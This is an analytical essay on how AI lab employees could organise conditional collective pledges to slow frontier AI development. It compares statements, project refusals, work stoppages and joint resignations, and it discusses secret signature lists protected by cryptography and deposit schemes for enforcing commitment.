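Resigning is expensive mainly because of stock. Employees usually receive shares that vest (become theirs to keep) over several years, and they lose any unvested shares when they leave. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, one-millionth of the company would be worth $2 million. OpenAI was reportedly hoping for a valuation of more than $1 trillion, though its listing had slipped towards 2027.

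Suppose an employee earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million of stock that vests evenly over the next three years. (These figures are invented.) If she resigns and spends six months without a job, she loses the $3 million and another $200,000 in pay. If she stops work for two months without pay, she loses about $67,000, plus about $167,000 in stock if the lab suspends her vesting while she is out.

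Refusing a project or signing a statement costs her nothing directly, but if the lab dismisses her for it, she loses the stock just as if she had resigned. Each percentage point of dismissal risk costs her about $30,000 on average. Even with a 10% risk of dismissal, a two-month stoppage would cost her roughly $530,000, a sixth of what resigning would.

A rival lab might replace the stock a signer gives up by resigning, which would make quitting much cheaper. But a pledge to quit would have to bar signers from joining rivals, which the $500 contract did not do, so signers should count the full value of that stock as a loss.

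A walkout just before a stock market listing would alarm investors, so the lab has the most to lose then, but its employees are also waiting for their shares to become easy to sell. Companies usually bar staff from selling for up to six months after a listing. Once that period ends, an employee who has sold $5 million of vested shares can more easily risk losing $3 million of unvested ones.

For employees on work visas, losing the job can matter more than losing the money. The 60-day limit for H-1B holders also applies to people on several other US work visas, whether they resign or are fired. Joining a strike doesn't by itself end an H-1B worker's status, so striking is much safer for her than resigning, as long as the lab doesn't fire her. Non-profits could offer to sponsor people who leave, but only for real jobs, and few could create 100 research jobs in two months.

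Some employees have lost their jobs for speaking out, although employers usually dispute the reason. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* describes a Google DeepMind engineer who used emails, internal forums and flyers to criticise the company's work for the Israeli military. Google dismissed the engineer in September 2025. The engineer is suing, and Google says the account doesn't accurately reflect the facts. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says that each got a different reason, in meetings that all took place at 2pm. Colleagues who hear about cases like these will probably think dismissal is more likely than they did before, although the cases don't show how likely it is.

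US legal protection for concerted activity also covers some political advocacy, as the Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978, discussed in the newsletter HR NEWS). The advocacy has to relate to the workers' interests as employees, so a stoppage demanding slower research for humanity's sake probably wouldn't qualify. Supervisors don't have this protection, and a company can permanently replace strikers unless they are striking over an unfair labour practice.

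### The four actions compared

The costs below are for the employee in the example.

| Pledged action | Cost to the signer | Pressure on the lab | Reversibility | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint public statement | $30,000 for each percentage point of dismissal risk | Low at first; can hurt recruitment and encourage others to speak | Signers keep their jobs but can't make their names secret again | Very easy, since anyone can read the names |
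| Refusal of specified projects | The same dismissal risk | High only if the lab can't find other people or AI systems to do the work | Signers can resume the work at any time | Hard, since only managers and close colleagues know who does what |
| Two-month stoppage | About $234,000, plus the dismissal risk | High if key teams take part, but the lab knows when it will end | Signers go back on a set date, or earlier if the lab agrees to their demands | Fairly easy in an office, harder with remote work |
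| Joint resignation | About $3.2 million, and the 60 days begin for visa holders | Highest on the day, then lower as the lab hires replacements | The lab would have to take them back | Easy, since a person's departure soon becomes known |

Signers who stop work can offer to return early if the lab makes a concession. People who have resigned can offer to come back too, but by then the lab may have filled their jobs, and some will have found work they prefer. A threat to resign can therefore give signers more leverage than resigning. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back by threatening to leave, and almost none of them had to resign.

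### Two public exits

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His announcement reached a huge audience and prompted senior people still at Anthropic to speak out. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credited the resignation with drawing wide attention to AI safety.

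It is much harder to find a change in what the labs built. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic had begun before Coxon resigned. The day after his announcement, OpenAI told reporters that it was already training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Companies made new safety commitments later in September, and his resignation may well have contributed, but with so many other things happening that month, nobody can say how much.

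Other people left around the same time, for different reasons and on different days. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on tools for chip design at Google, wrote that AI was progressing too fast. But according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he said his departure had nothing to do with the recent viral resignations, and that he had chosen the date long before because of a backpacking trip. He expected his leaving to have a very small effect. A lab can treat 20 separate resignations over a few months as personal decisions, but it can't do that if the same 20 people resign on one day and give one reason.

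Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, reports that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working in April, the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. She acted alone, and her absence would have looked like ordinary time off to anyone who didn't know her reason.

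She later wished that more people had done it together. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, in remarks that HR NEWS took from her interviews with The Intercept and Democracy Now!. After leaving, she told Steinhorn that a strike wasn't close, but that the companies couldn't withstand one because systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need people to maintain them continuously. Her claim about the companies is plausible, but it remains a guess because no frontier lab has yet had to run its models through a long strike.

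Liguori's resignation won a concession on Google's non-disparagement clause. The company's employment contracts barred staff from disparaging it for life, and she criticised it anyway, at the risk of a lawsuit. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This makes it less risky for the next person to leave and speak out. But Google kept the military contracts that she had resigned over, even though other researchers quit for similar reasons. *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (Hindustan Times) reports that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, doubted that Google could monitor how the US military uses its technology in classified settings.

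In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military AI contract, and several resigned. Fortune (2026) says that this eventually forced Google to abandon the contract, but that employees have since lost much of that leverage. In 2025, several hundred employees asked Google to restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and it didn't. The comparison is rough, because Google's attitude to military work had changed in between, but it suggests that a few resignations achieve more when thousands of employees who stay have signed the same demand.

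### The dispute over quitting

In late 2026, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about whether worried employees should quit even if nobody joins them. Alexander opposes the view that they should, which he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Its supporters think an employee who takes the danger seriously should leave whether she works on capabilities or safety, and even if she thinks her lab is better than its rivals.

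Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, a lot depends on whether people inside the labs can make powerful AI safe while the race continues. If everyone who worries about the danger has left, the people who worry least will be in charge of that work. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 25%, but thinks a really good effort without a global pause would succeed more than 90% of the time, which would mean that careful insiders can make a big difference.

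Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for a world without a pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he doesn't accept "someone else would build it" as one. He thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously help the campaign for a pause. He concedes that losing every cautious employee would hurt the labs' safety work, but he doubts that losing one more would, and thinks it could even help. He is less confident that insiders would succeed, and sees several ways the chance of disaster could exceed 90%.

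Their practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears, as Mowshowitz himself says. It depends largely on how much good insiders can do and how many of them leave. A joint resignation complicates both men's arguments because it would be large enough to put real pressure on a lab and to remove most of its cautious staff. Mowshowitz's point about a single additional departure doesn't apply if 300 people leave on the same day.

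Others argue for staying, because employees have more leverage while the company still needs them. DeepMind's personnel managers worry a great deal about losing staff, according to Steinhorn, and the company hasn't laid anyone off in years. Wiblin thinks labs fear that their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He wants staff to object loudly inside the company and sometimes to quit publicly. But an employee can stay a long time and get nothing for it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner describes campaigning inside the company for months before he gave up. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he watched powerful ethicists and institutions choose silence.

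A peer condition answers one objection to quitting, that a single departure changes nothing. It also helps with the fear that a less careful lab will take the lead, but only if that lab's employees sign too.

Resigning together doesn't answer Alexander's worry about who remains. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are cautious, and all 300 resign. If the lab gives in, losing them may not matter much. If it doesn't, it continues with the other 700, none of them cautious. If the 300 instead stopped work for two months and the lab didn't give in, most of them would return, so a stoppage fits his view much better.

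A pledge that takes effect only when enough colleagues sign also doesn't satisfy someone who shares Mowshowitz's moral objection. If building the technology is wrong, it is still wrong when only 120 of the required 300 people have signed. Such a person has a reason to leave now, and leaving would remove one of the most likely signers. The pledge is better suited to people who would stay if they had to act alone.

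### How a lab can get round a refusal

Refusing specified projects seems like a good compromise because signers keep their pay, stock and influence inside the lab, but only the people working on a project can withhold work from it. Liguori, for example, was developing ways to route power through electrical grids, which she described to Breese as "building the nice face of the devil", so a promise to refuse military projects would have required nothing of her.

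Managers can also reassign staff to cover for people who refuse certain work. Suppose 30 of the 50 people on a project refuse to continue. If nobody replaced them, the project would lose 60% of its staff. But if the lab transfers ten people from other teams and AI agents do the work of another ten, the project loses only the equivalent of ten people, or 20%. The 30 refusers may even help the project unintentionally by filling the jobs that the ten transferred people left.

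Organisers can prevent some of this through the wording. Signers could promise to refuse "any work whose main purpose is to train this model, including its tools and data, and any task that frees someone else to do that work". The last clause would stop signers from helping indirectly by taking over a colleague's other tasks, but it is difficult to apply because almost any task in a busy lab frees somebody. Signers could also refuse to supervise AI agents that take over the project or to check the agents' output. That would work only while the agents need supervision, and the lab has a strong incentive to reduce that need.

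An employee who refuses a project also needs other work to move to. O'Callahan found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that wouldn't speed up AI, according to Financial Express. DeepMind's management argues that the right of refusal its unionising staff want isn't open to negotiation, because staff can bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. Without that right, a manager can treat refusal as a failure to do the job, and a signer who expected a small risk may be close to dismissal.

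### Moving from a statement to a departure

Signers can combine several actions in a graduated pledge, starting with one that requires little sacrifice and moving to one that requires more only if the lab doesn't respond. For example, 300 signers might publish a statement as soon as a panel finds that the lab has crossed a red line. If the lab hasn't fixed the problem 14 days later, they would refuse to work on the model concerned. After another 30 days without a fix, they would stop all capabilities work for two months, and if that also failed, they would resign together.

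This gives the lab several chances to settle before anyone loses much. It also helps signers judge one another's commitment. The researcher in the earlier example would stop work only if she were at least 71% sure that enough colleagues would too. Suppose she thinks the signers are equally likely to be committed or half-hearted, and that enough of them will stop only if they are committed. A committed group has a 95% chance of getting 300 names onto the statement, and a half-hearted group has a 20% chance. If 300 names appear, her confidence rises from 50% to about 83%, which is enough for her to stop work.

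This works only if signing the statement carries some risk. If it were so safe that a half-hearted group would reach 300 names 60% of the time, seeing 300 names would raise her confidence only to about 61%. A letter that the lab's management endorses, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in July, is therefore a poor first stage. She would learn much more from a statement that names the project and says the signers will refuse to work on it.

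But a graduated pledge is slow, and it shows the lab which employees may stop work. Managers could use the first 14 days to train replacements, offer bonuses to key signers or move them off the project. Events can also move faster than the pledge's timetable. If OpenAI's 7 August announcement that Astra might be Critical had triggered this pledge, the refusal would have begun on 21 August, a week before the company restarted its large training run. The stoppage would have begun on 20 September, nearly three weeks after OpenAI had confirmed the rating and declared its safeguards sufficient. For a fast-moving danger, signers might go straight to refusal and wait only a week before stopping work.

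Organisers could also let each person choose how far to go, and set a separate threshold for each stage. Perhaps 400 people would sign the statement, 250 would refuse the project, 150 would stop work and 40 would resign. Someone on an H-1B visa could then join the first two stages without promising to risk her right to stay in the country. The lab might learn that only 40 people were ready to leave, which would weaken the threat to resign, but 400 insincere promises to resign would be an even weaker threat.

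## How can signers be verified yet stay secret until the threshold is met?

A count of 300 signers is useful only if they are 300 different people who work at the lab. The easiest way for an employee to prove she is one of them is to give the organisers her name and write to them from her work address. Both steps create a record that her managers could find months before there are enough signers to protect her.

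Organisers could avoid this by collecting signatures in public, but a public list can stall as Granovetter's riot did. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives the example of a letter against an employer's policy that stops at three names. Two more colleagues agree with the letter, but each wants to be one of at least five signers, so neither will sign fourth. If someone collects their signatures privately and publishes both at once, the list grows from three names to five, and neither colleague appears on a list of fewer than five.

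The gain from a secret list may be modest, though. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) compares signing a secret list with deciding simultaneously whether to speak openly. In its worked example, conditions are rated from 0 (very hostile) to 1 (very favourable), and people start to sign a secret list at 0.618 and to speak openly at 0.643. Even this advantage depends on the names staying secret if the pledge fails. If they become public, the signers have run the same risk as signers of an open letter, with extra effort and no benefit.

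### Threats to the signers and to the count

| Threat | How it could happen | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| False signers | Outsiders invent employees or borrow their addresses | The pledge takes effect with too few real employees |
| Double signing | One employee signs from two addresses | The same |
| Infiltration | Managers ask loyal staff to sign | Managers learn the plans, or push the count over the threshold too early |
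| Leaks | An organiser talks, or somebody hacks the server | The lab gets a short list of names when the signers have least protection |
| Legal demands | A court orders the organisers to hand over their records | Even honest organisers have to give up names |
| Small tallies | The website shows seven signers in a team of eight | Managers can guess who signed without seeing a name |

Infiltration is hard to prevent because the infiltrators work at the lab and will pass any employment check. If 270 people sincerely sign a pledge with a threshold of 300, and managers get 30 loyal employees to sign it too, the website publishes all 300 names. The 30 can then announce that they have changed their minds, which leaves the lab with the names of 270 opponents whose strike is too small to work.

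Cashman works out how many extra signatures would protect against this. If up to 30 people might back out as soon as the list appears, the threshold should be 330. If the organisers are certain of 50 signers and think up to 10% of the others might be infiltrators, it should be 328. Both figures depend on a guess about the number of infiltrators, which the calculation doesn't provide a way to estimate. If a lab could persuade 200 loyal employees to sign, they would outnumber any margin the organisers could realistically add.

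### Trusting one organiser

The simplest arrangement is for one person or a small group to verify every signer and keep the names. Staff at Google and OpenAI relied on this in February 2026 for their open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the two companies' leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI models for mass surveillance within the United States or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers checked that each signer was a current employee, let people sign anonymously, and said they deleted anonymous signers' data within 24 hours.

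The number of signers grew quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* then put the total at more than 450, about half of whom had chosen to give their names. By 28 February, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported a total of nearly a thousand.

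So several hundred lab employees were willing to trust an organiser with their names, at least for a day. They still took some risk, because copies of a name can survive in an inbox or a backup after the original is deleted, and an employer may be able to see which websites its staff visit on a work laptop. Deletion also makes the count harder to check. Once the organisers have erased an anonymous signer's details, they can't tell whether she signs again, and nobody else can confirm that she exists.

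The letter's anonymous signers could stay anonymous permanently, but the organisers of a conditional pledge have to reveal the signers' names when it reaches the threshold. They therefore can't use the same deletion rule and would have to keep the names for as long as the pledge stayed open, which could be months or years.

Cashman derives a formula for how sure a signer must be that the organisers are genuine. With the figures from the earlier example, joining a successful stoppage is worth $60,000 to her, signing costs $1,000, and being treated as a failed striker costs $150,000. If she gives an honest pledge a 50% chance of success, signing it is worth $29,000 on average. If the pledge is a trap and the organisers pass her name to the lab, she loses $151,000. She should therefore sign only if she is at least 84% sure that the organisers are genuine. If she gives an honest pledge only a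 20% chance of success, she needs to be at least 93% sure.

A law firm, a union or a regulator might earn this much trust more easily than an unknown person running a website. Cashman suggests that such a custodian could hold the list under strict access rules, with audits and contractual penalties for misconduct. But a court could still order the custodian to disclose it. IPTF, a privacy project hosted on the Ethereum blockchain's website, points out that petition operators often keep the evidence of people's eligibility, such as passport scans or login records, and that a subpoena or a hacker can expose it. EthSystems' *Resilient Civic Participation* describes a petition system designed on the assumption that anyone who can be subpoenaed eventually will be.

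That may be too pessimistic for a small pledge. But a lab that suspected signers of leaking its secrets would have a reason to ask a court for the list, and in October OpenAI accused three of its researchers of leaking. Organisers can protect people by deleting unneeded records early. If they wait until a lawsuit has begun, they may be destroying evidence.

### Information escrows and Callisto

Victims of harassment face a similar problem when several have been harassed by the same person and none wants to be the first to complain. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed that each victim give her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if a stated condition is met. For example, a victim could ask the intermediary to forward her complaint once at least one other person has accused the same man. The paper also discusses using such escrows for corporate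 whistleblowing.

Callisto, a non-profit, built an escrow of this kind for reports of sexual misconduct. A survivor enters an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number, email address or social media account. The system looks for another survivor who has entered the same identifier. Callisto says that it then contacts each of them. Rajan, its chief technology officer, explained that encryption keeps the entries unreadable until there is a match, and that only a counsellor can read them then. Callisto set up the counsellors' role so that their conversations with survivors would be legally privileged, which would make it harder for a court to demand them.

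Thirteen universities with more than 100,000 students in total had adopted Callisto at one stage, and Aker (2022) covered its arrival at Yale. In an interview published by TED, its founder hoped to reach a million students by 2021. These figures count the students who could have used Callisto, so they are a poor guide to how many matches it made or whether any perpetrator faced consequences.

A pledge is harder to run than Callisto in two ways. Callisto can act when two people name the same perpetrator, but the organisers of a pledge may have to keep hundreds of names secret until the last person needed has signed. Callisto also gives a match to one counsellor, who can discuss the next step with each survivor. The organisers of a pledge would reveal the names to everybody, including the employer.

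False reports are a danger in both cases. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a protocol, WhoToo, that reveals accusations to a legal counsellor once there are enough of them, and lets someone trace an accusation that turns out to be false. A pledge could use the same idea to find out who signed with a stolen identity. Tracing would not help against infiltrators, who sign under their own names.

### A design that doesn't depend on one person

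With cryptography, the organisers can divide the work so that nobody can read the list alone. Cashman sets out a design that would work roughly like this for a lab:

1. The organisers fix the exact wording, the threshold and the closing date, so that they can't change the promise after people have signed.
2. A registrar checks that each person works at the lab and gives her a credential, a piece of data that only she controls. People can register before any pledge exists, so registering doesn't show that somebody plans to sign one.
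3. When she signs, her computer encrypts her name and signature. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the website that the encrypted record contains a valid credential without revealing whose it is.
4. Her computer also attaches a one-time token calculated from her credential and the pledge. If she signs again, she produces the same token and the website rejects it. She would have an unrelated token for any other pledge, so nobody can connect the two.
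5. On the closing date, a group of trustees checks the count. If it has reached the threshold, they combine their parts of the decryption key and publish all the names. If it hasn't, they destroy their parts and the website deletes the records.

The registrar is the hardest part to arrange at an AI lab, because no lab is likely to certify its staff for this purpose. In principle, employees could instead rely on the digital signature that company mail servers normally add to the messages they send. An employee could prove that her lab's server had signed an email she sent, without revealing her address or the text. An ordinary work email would do, so the lab would have no unusual message in its records to investigate.

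If her computer calculated the token from her work address alone, the lab could calculate the token for all 1,000 addresses in its directory and see which ones matched. If it used the particular email instead, she could sign twice by choosing a second email. Callisto protects phone numbers and addresses from the same kind of guessing partly with an oblivious pseudorandom function, in which a server mixes its own secret into the calculation without seeing what the user typed. A pledge could use this too, so that the lab couldn't calculate the tokens by itself.

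This would do much to solve the problem of checking work addresses, which *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* left open. Some risk would remain, since the employee would still have to copy an email from her work account and trust the software that processed it.

### Splitting the key

The trustees can share the decryption key using Shamir secret sharing. Suppose the key is 12 and any three of the five trustees should be able to recover it. A computer picks a curve that starts at 12, such as 12 + 5x + 2x², and gives each trustee the curve's height at a different point. Trustees 1 to 5 receive 19, 30, 45, 64 and 87.

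If the trustees holding 19, 30 and 45 meet, they see that the numbers rise by 11 and then by 15. On a curve of this kind, the rise grows by the same amount each time, here 4, so the rise before 11 was 7 and the curve started at 19 − 7 = 12, which is the key. The trustees holding 19 and 30 can't work this out alone because they don't know the third number. If it were 45, the key would be 12, but if it were 46, the key would be 13. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. The trustees can also create the key jointly, so that no single computer ever holds all of it.

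Splitting the key protects signers well if the trustees are independent. Suppose any three of five trustees can unlock the names, and each has a 5% chance of leaking their share. The names would leak about 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for a single custodian who is equally likely to leak. If each trustee also has a 10% chance of being unavailable on the closing date, there is about a 1% chance that fewer than three can take part and the names stay locked. Requiring all five would make a leak almost impossible, but there would be a 41% chance that at least one was unavailable. The trustees should also live in different countries, so that no single court can order three of them to unlock the names.

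Trustees could also refuse to open a successful list. *SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) describes a petition that avoids leaving this decision until the end by releasing fragments of the key as people sign, so the names become readable once there are enough signatures. However, every false signature also brings the list closer to opening. Breuer built a working demonstration, but it is not yet a service that people could trust with their jobs.

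Cryptography can't show whether a signer is sincere. It also can't protect an employee who signs on a laptop that her employer monitors, or who tells a friend who tells a manager. Encryption hides what she sends but not when, and a lab could compare the times of new signatures with its own network records. Signers also have to trust that the trustees destroyed their shares after a failed pledge. Cashman acknowledges that somebody still has to build and audit his design.

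### The tools that exist

Spartacus.app is probably the closest thing to a ready-made platform. It combines conditional commitments with what its founders call "transitional anonymity", in which participants are anonymous at first but not permanently. Its first version went live in June 2024 after a grant from Astral Codex Ten. In a spring 2026 update, Braunstein, who runs it, said he had spent much of 2025 trying to interest unions and non-profits, and that his small pilots rarely reached their thresholds. His second developer had disappeared in January with no handover, and the organisation had enough money for another eight to ten weeks.

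Braunstein had since found a more experienced engineer and decided to focus on AI safety. Nine organisations had written non-binding letters saying they would try the platform if it got funding, including a New York group that wanted to use it for AI safety pledges. In his update, he mentions a complete rewrite of the code but no outside security audit. An audit of the old version would be of limited use, so lab employees would need to see an audit of the new one before they signed anything that could get them fired.

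The platform's finances are a security problem too. Signers of a pledge meant to stay open for two years need to know what will happen to their names if the operator closes after one. *CollAction history and lessons learned*, written by people who built a similar site, mentions that Pledgebank, an earlier British site, went offline in 2015.

The petition system that EthSystems describes would handle this better, because people could check the result years after the operator had gone. EthSystems says the same design would suit employee-organising lists. However, IPTF still labels it a "concept" and notes that it depends on other systems to issue credentials and hide where signatures come from. The signing period would normally have to end within about 18 days. The design also never creates a list of names, so people who signed a pledge couldn't learn from it who would be stopping work with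 them. It would better suit the anonymous survey that was supposed to come before the May 2026 pledge.

Blind, an app where people discuss their employers anonymously, suggests that many tech workers will verify a work email address if they get something useful in return. But Blind isn't designed to release names once a threshold is met, and complaining about a manager is much less risky than promising to strike.

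### Showing or hiding the count

A visible count, such as the one the May 2026 proposal would publish for each unnamed lab, can encourage people to join. "We Will Not Be Divided" gives a further reason to show where employees stand. It accuses the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other will give in, and says "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

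A low count could discourage people from signing, although economic theory suggests that a threshold softens the effect. In *Information Cascades and Threshold Implementation*, Cong and Xiao modelled crowdfunding campaigns in which people can see what others chose before them. In similar models without a threshold, a few early refusals can lead everyone else to refuse. In their model, an all-or-nothing threshold prevents this, because early supporters know that the project will go ahead only if enough later people also support it. But lab employees are in a different position from crowdfunding backers, who get their money back if the campaign fails and don't have an employer watching the count.

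For managers, a count stuck at 40 is evidence that they can ignore the pledge. Detailed counts can also identify people. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published an open letter about AI that listed its 1,235 staff signers by job title and part of the company instead of by name. This reveals little about someone in a large department, but a manager who sees an unusual job title next to the name of a small team may know who signed. Timing can reveal just as much. If the count for "Org. B" rises from 98 to 99 an hour after an organiser has lunch with someone, hiding the lab's name does little to protect that person.

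Cashman distinguishes failure privacy, which keeps the names secret if a pledge fails, from attempt privacy, which keeps the employer from learning that anybody tried. A group of ten colleagues might manage both. But for a pledge that needs 300 signers, the organisers may have to approach 1,000 people, and if each has a 0.5% chance of telling a manager, the chance that somebody does is above 99%. Organisers at a large lab should therefore assume that management will hear about the pledge, and focus on protecting the names and the number of signers.

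Organisers could publish nothing until 100 people have signed, then update the total once a week, rounded down to the nearest 25. If each lab has a quota, they could announce how many labs have met theirs without giving the figures. A hidden count would require more trust than a public one, because a dishonest organiser could pretend that a successful pledge had failed. To address this, Cashman proposes that the website give every signer a receipt. Signers who think their signatures have gone missing could then take their receipts privately to an independent auditor.

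### Agreeing to be named

An employee may sign in March, when being named seems remote, and feel differently in November when the count reaches 290. When the February letter had more than 450 signers, about half were still anonymous. Some may have signed anonymously when the list was much shorter and never reconsidered. But others presumably wouldn't have given their names in a group of any size, and they wouldn't sign a pledge that eventually names everyone.

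*Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions* (Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which students at the University of California, Berkeley, voted on whether transgender women should take part in women's college sports. Some voted anonymously and some publicly. Students in a third group voted anonymously but could choose a threshold, and their votes became public only if enough others had voted the same way. Public voting nearly doubled abstentions and reduced support for the stigmatised option. Voting with thresholds removed both effects and still revealed a third of the votes.

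Two-thirds of the votes stayed secret even though the students weren't risking their careers. Letting each signer of a pledge choose her own threshold would probably bring in more people, but some would set it too high. If 320 people sign and 60 of them insist on being among at least 500, the organisers can name only 260, which isn't enough for a threshold of 300.

Secrecy after the threshold is met matters more for a joint statement than for a work stoppage. The risk of signing a statement comes entirely from being named. An employee who stops work for two months will be absent whether or not a website publishes her name, so publishing it tells her manager little new.

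Organisers could follow Callisto and contact everyone again before releasing anything. When the count reached the threshold, each signer would have three days to confirm privately, and the website would publish the names only if at least 300 people confirmed. Nobody would then be surprised to see their name in the news. But everyone would also get another chance to back out just as the promise starts to feel real, so the organisers would need some extra signatures at this stage too.

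## Can deposits, contracts or reputation make signers keep their word?

On the morning a stoppage begins, every signer can still go to work. In the earlier example, the researcher keeps her promise only if she is at least 71% sure that enough others will keep theirs, and the free rider would still rather work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* includes no deposit and no penalty for breaking the pledge, so its signers would have only conscience and reputation as reasons to keep their word. Organisers could also make it more expensive to stay at work or less expensive to stop.

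### Deposits

Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, designed a deposit scheme for groups that have no authority able to punish free riders. The scheme asks everyone to pay a deposit before deciding whether to contribute. Once everyone has paid, each person gets their deposit back only if they contribute. If anyone refuses to pay, those who paid get their money back and no one has to contribute. When the deposit is large enough, paying it and then contributing is an equilibrium.

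This design works only if everyone takes part. In a pledge that needs 300 signers out of 1,000 employees, the other 700 never put money down. Deposits may therefore make signers keep their word, but they give nobody a reason to sign.

The deposit also has to be fairly large. If enough others stop work, the free rider saves $40,000 by staying, so a $45,000 deposit would change his mind. But a signer who stops work when too few others do loses $150,000, so if she expected the walkout to fail, she would rather forfeit the $45,000. Only a deposit above $150,000 makes stopping work her best choice whatever she expects of her colleagues. A $10,000 deposit only lowers how confident the researcher must be that enough others will stop, from 71% to 67%.

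McEvoy, who studied deposits as a way to enforce international environmental agreements, argues that a penalty must be big enough to deter people and that somebody must actually be willing to impose it. Deposits do well on the latter point because the custodian already has the money. The organisers still have to settle several details:

- **Custody.** A law firm or bank could hold the money in a separate account. Payments leave records that connect signers to the pledge, so deposits make secrecy harder.
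- **Withdrawal.** Signers need a cut-off date, or anyone having doubts could take the money back the day before the trigger.
- **Proof.** A signer who resigns can show the custodian a letter confirming her last day. For a stoppage, the custodian might accept a signed statement that two other signers confirm. An outsider could hardly check whether someone has refused a particular project.
- **Forfeits.** The organisers shouldn't keep the money, because they would then profit from broken promises. If they gave it to a cause that signers support, losing it would hurt less. They could divide it among the people who stopped work, but if 31 of 330 signers each lost $10,000, the other 299 would get only about $1,037 each, and they would have a reason to accuse their colleagues.
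- **Disputes.** An arbitrator could rule within 30 days, using a list of accepted excuses such as serious illness or dismissal before the start date.

The custodian also needs a rule for unclear cases. If it returns the money unless somebody proves a breach, most people who break their word will get their deposits back. If it keeps the money unless the signer proves she complied, honest signers may need documents that only the lab can provide.

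### $10,000 against $1 million of stock

Suppose each signer has $1 million of unvested stock. Ignoring lost pay, resigning costs her all of it, while a stoppage with a 10% risk of dismissal costs her $100,000 on average. The amount she would give up to keep her word can measure her conviction.

| What she would give up to keep her word | Deposit needed to make her resign | Deposit needed to make her join the stoppage |
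|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | $100,000 |
| $95,000 | $905,000 | $5,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | None |
| $995,000 | $5,000 | None |
| $1.2 million | None | None |

A $10,000 deposit affects only people who were almost willing to act without it. It would make the person in the fourth row resign and the person in the second row join the stoppage, but it would not change anyone else's decision in the table. If the convictions of 330 signers were spread evenly between zero and $1 million, the deposit would change about three people's decisions, whether the pledge was to resign or to join a stoppage.

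A deposit large enough to bind most signers would put many people off signing. With no deposit, the researcher should sign if she thinks the pledge has more than a 1.7% chance of success. Suppose instead that her deposit is held for two years without interest, when she could have earned 4% a year elsewhere. She should then sign only if the chance of success is above 3% for a $10,000 deposit, or above 22% for $150,000. With a $1 million deposit, she should never sign, because she would lose $80,000 in interest, which is more than she would gain from a successful walkout.

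An account that pays interest would remove this cost, but she could still lose the deposit through a mistaken ruling or a family emergency. A 5% risk of losing $150,000 costs her $7,500 on average. An employee whose wealth is mostly in stock she can't yet sell may not have $150,000 to deposit.

The organisers could wait until enough people had signed, then collect deposits during the days when signers confirm they are willing to be named. Signers would then be without their money for weeks instead of years, and there would be no bank records of the deposits while the list was short. But some signers would probably back out when asked for money.

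### A contract to stop smoking

Some people use deposits to hold themselves to personal goals. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested such a contract with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered a randomly chosen 781 of them a savings account that they could pay into but not withdraw from for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back. The bank gave the money to charity if a smoker failed or didn't take the test, but it allowed three extra weeks to anyone with a good reason for missing the appointment.

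Only 83 people, or 11%, signed up. A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group, an improvement of more than a third. The range depends on how the researchers accounted for people who weren't tested.

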